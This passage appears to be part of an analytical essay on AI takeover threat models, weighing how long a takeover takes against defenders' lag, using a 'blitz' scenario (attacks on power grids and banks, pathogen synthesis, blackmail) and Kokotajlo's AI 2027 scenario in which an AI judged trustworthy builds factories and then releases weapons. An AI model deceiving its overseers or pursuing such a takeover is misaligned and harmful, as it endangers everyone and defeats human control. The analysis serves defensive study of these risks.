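The comparison of T with L + D fails if a takeover needs no visible build-up. otto.barten and Martin describe a slow takeover, in which an AI system first works its way into the economy and gains control of factories, and a "blitz" that begins inside the laboratory during or soon after development. In a blitz, the system uses what already exists. It might attack power grids and banks, threaten nuclear reactors, order the synthesis of known pathogens or blackmail people, and only afterwards pay or force people to build robots for it. T is then close to zero, so any lag is too long unless the defenses are already in place. But otto.barten and Martin expect a blitz from a system without deep strategic foresight, so it is more likely to fail than a slow takeover.

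A build-up can also be visible without alarming anyone. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases its weapons in mid-2030. If T is counted from the start of that expansion, it is about three months, and defenders with a six-month lag have no chance. But the leaders had decided in late 2027 that the AI was trustworthy, and the industrial growth that followed looked like success. If T is counted from that decision, it is about two and a half years, more than enough for defenders who need 12 months. Kokotajlo can therefore accept that a takeover takes years and still expect people to lose, because nobody starts to respond.

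Defenders also lose time before they notice a threat. A delay like the 84 days in the Medicare case would use up nearly all of a three-month build-up. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks being able to tell whether an AI system is aligned matters more than being able to build an aligned one at human level. A reliable test for alignment would let defenders respond earlier, which could help them more than cutting a few months from their lag.

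Finally, defenders who are ready in time can still lose. A longer build-up gives them more time, but it also gives the attacker more weapons. Kokotajlo's example is France, which might protect its power grid and networks from a superintelligence and still face a huge force of robots and drones made in both America and China. He accepts that protected networks could prevent a sudden knockout, but France would then have to win a war against that force.
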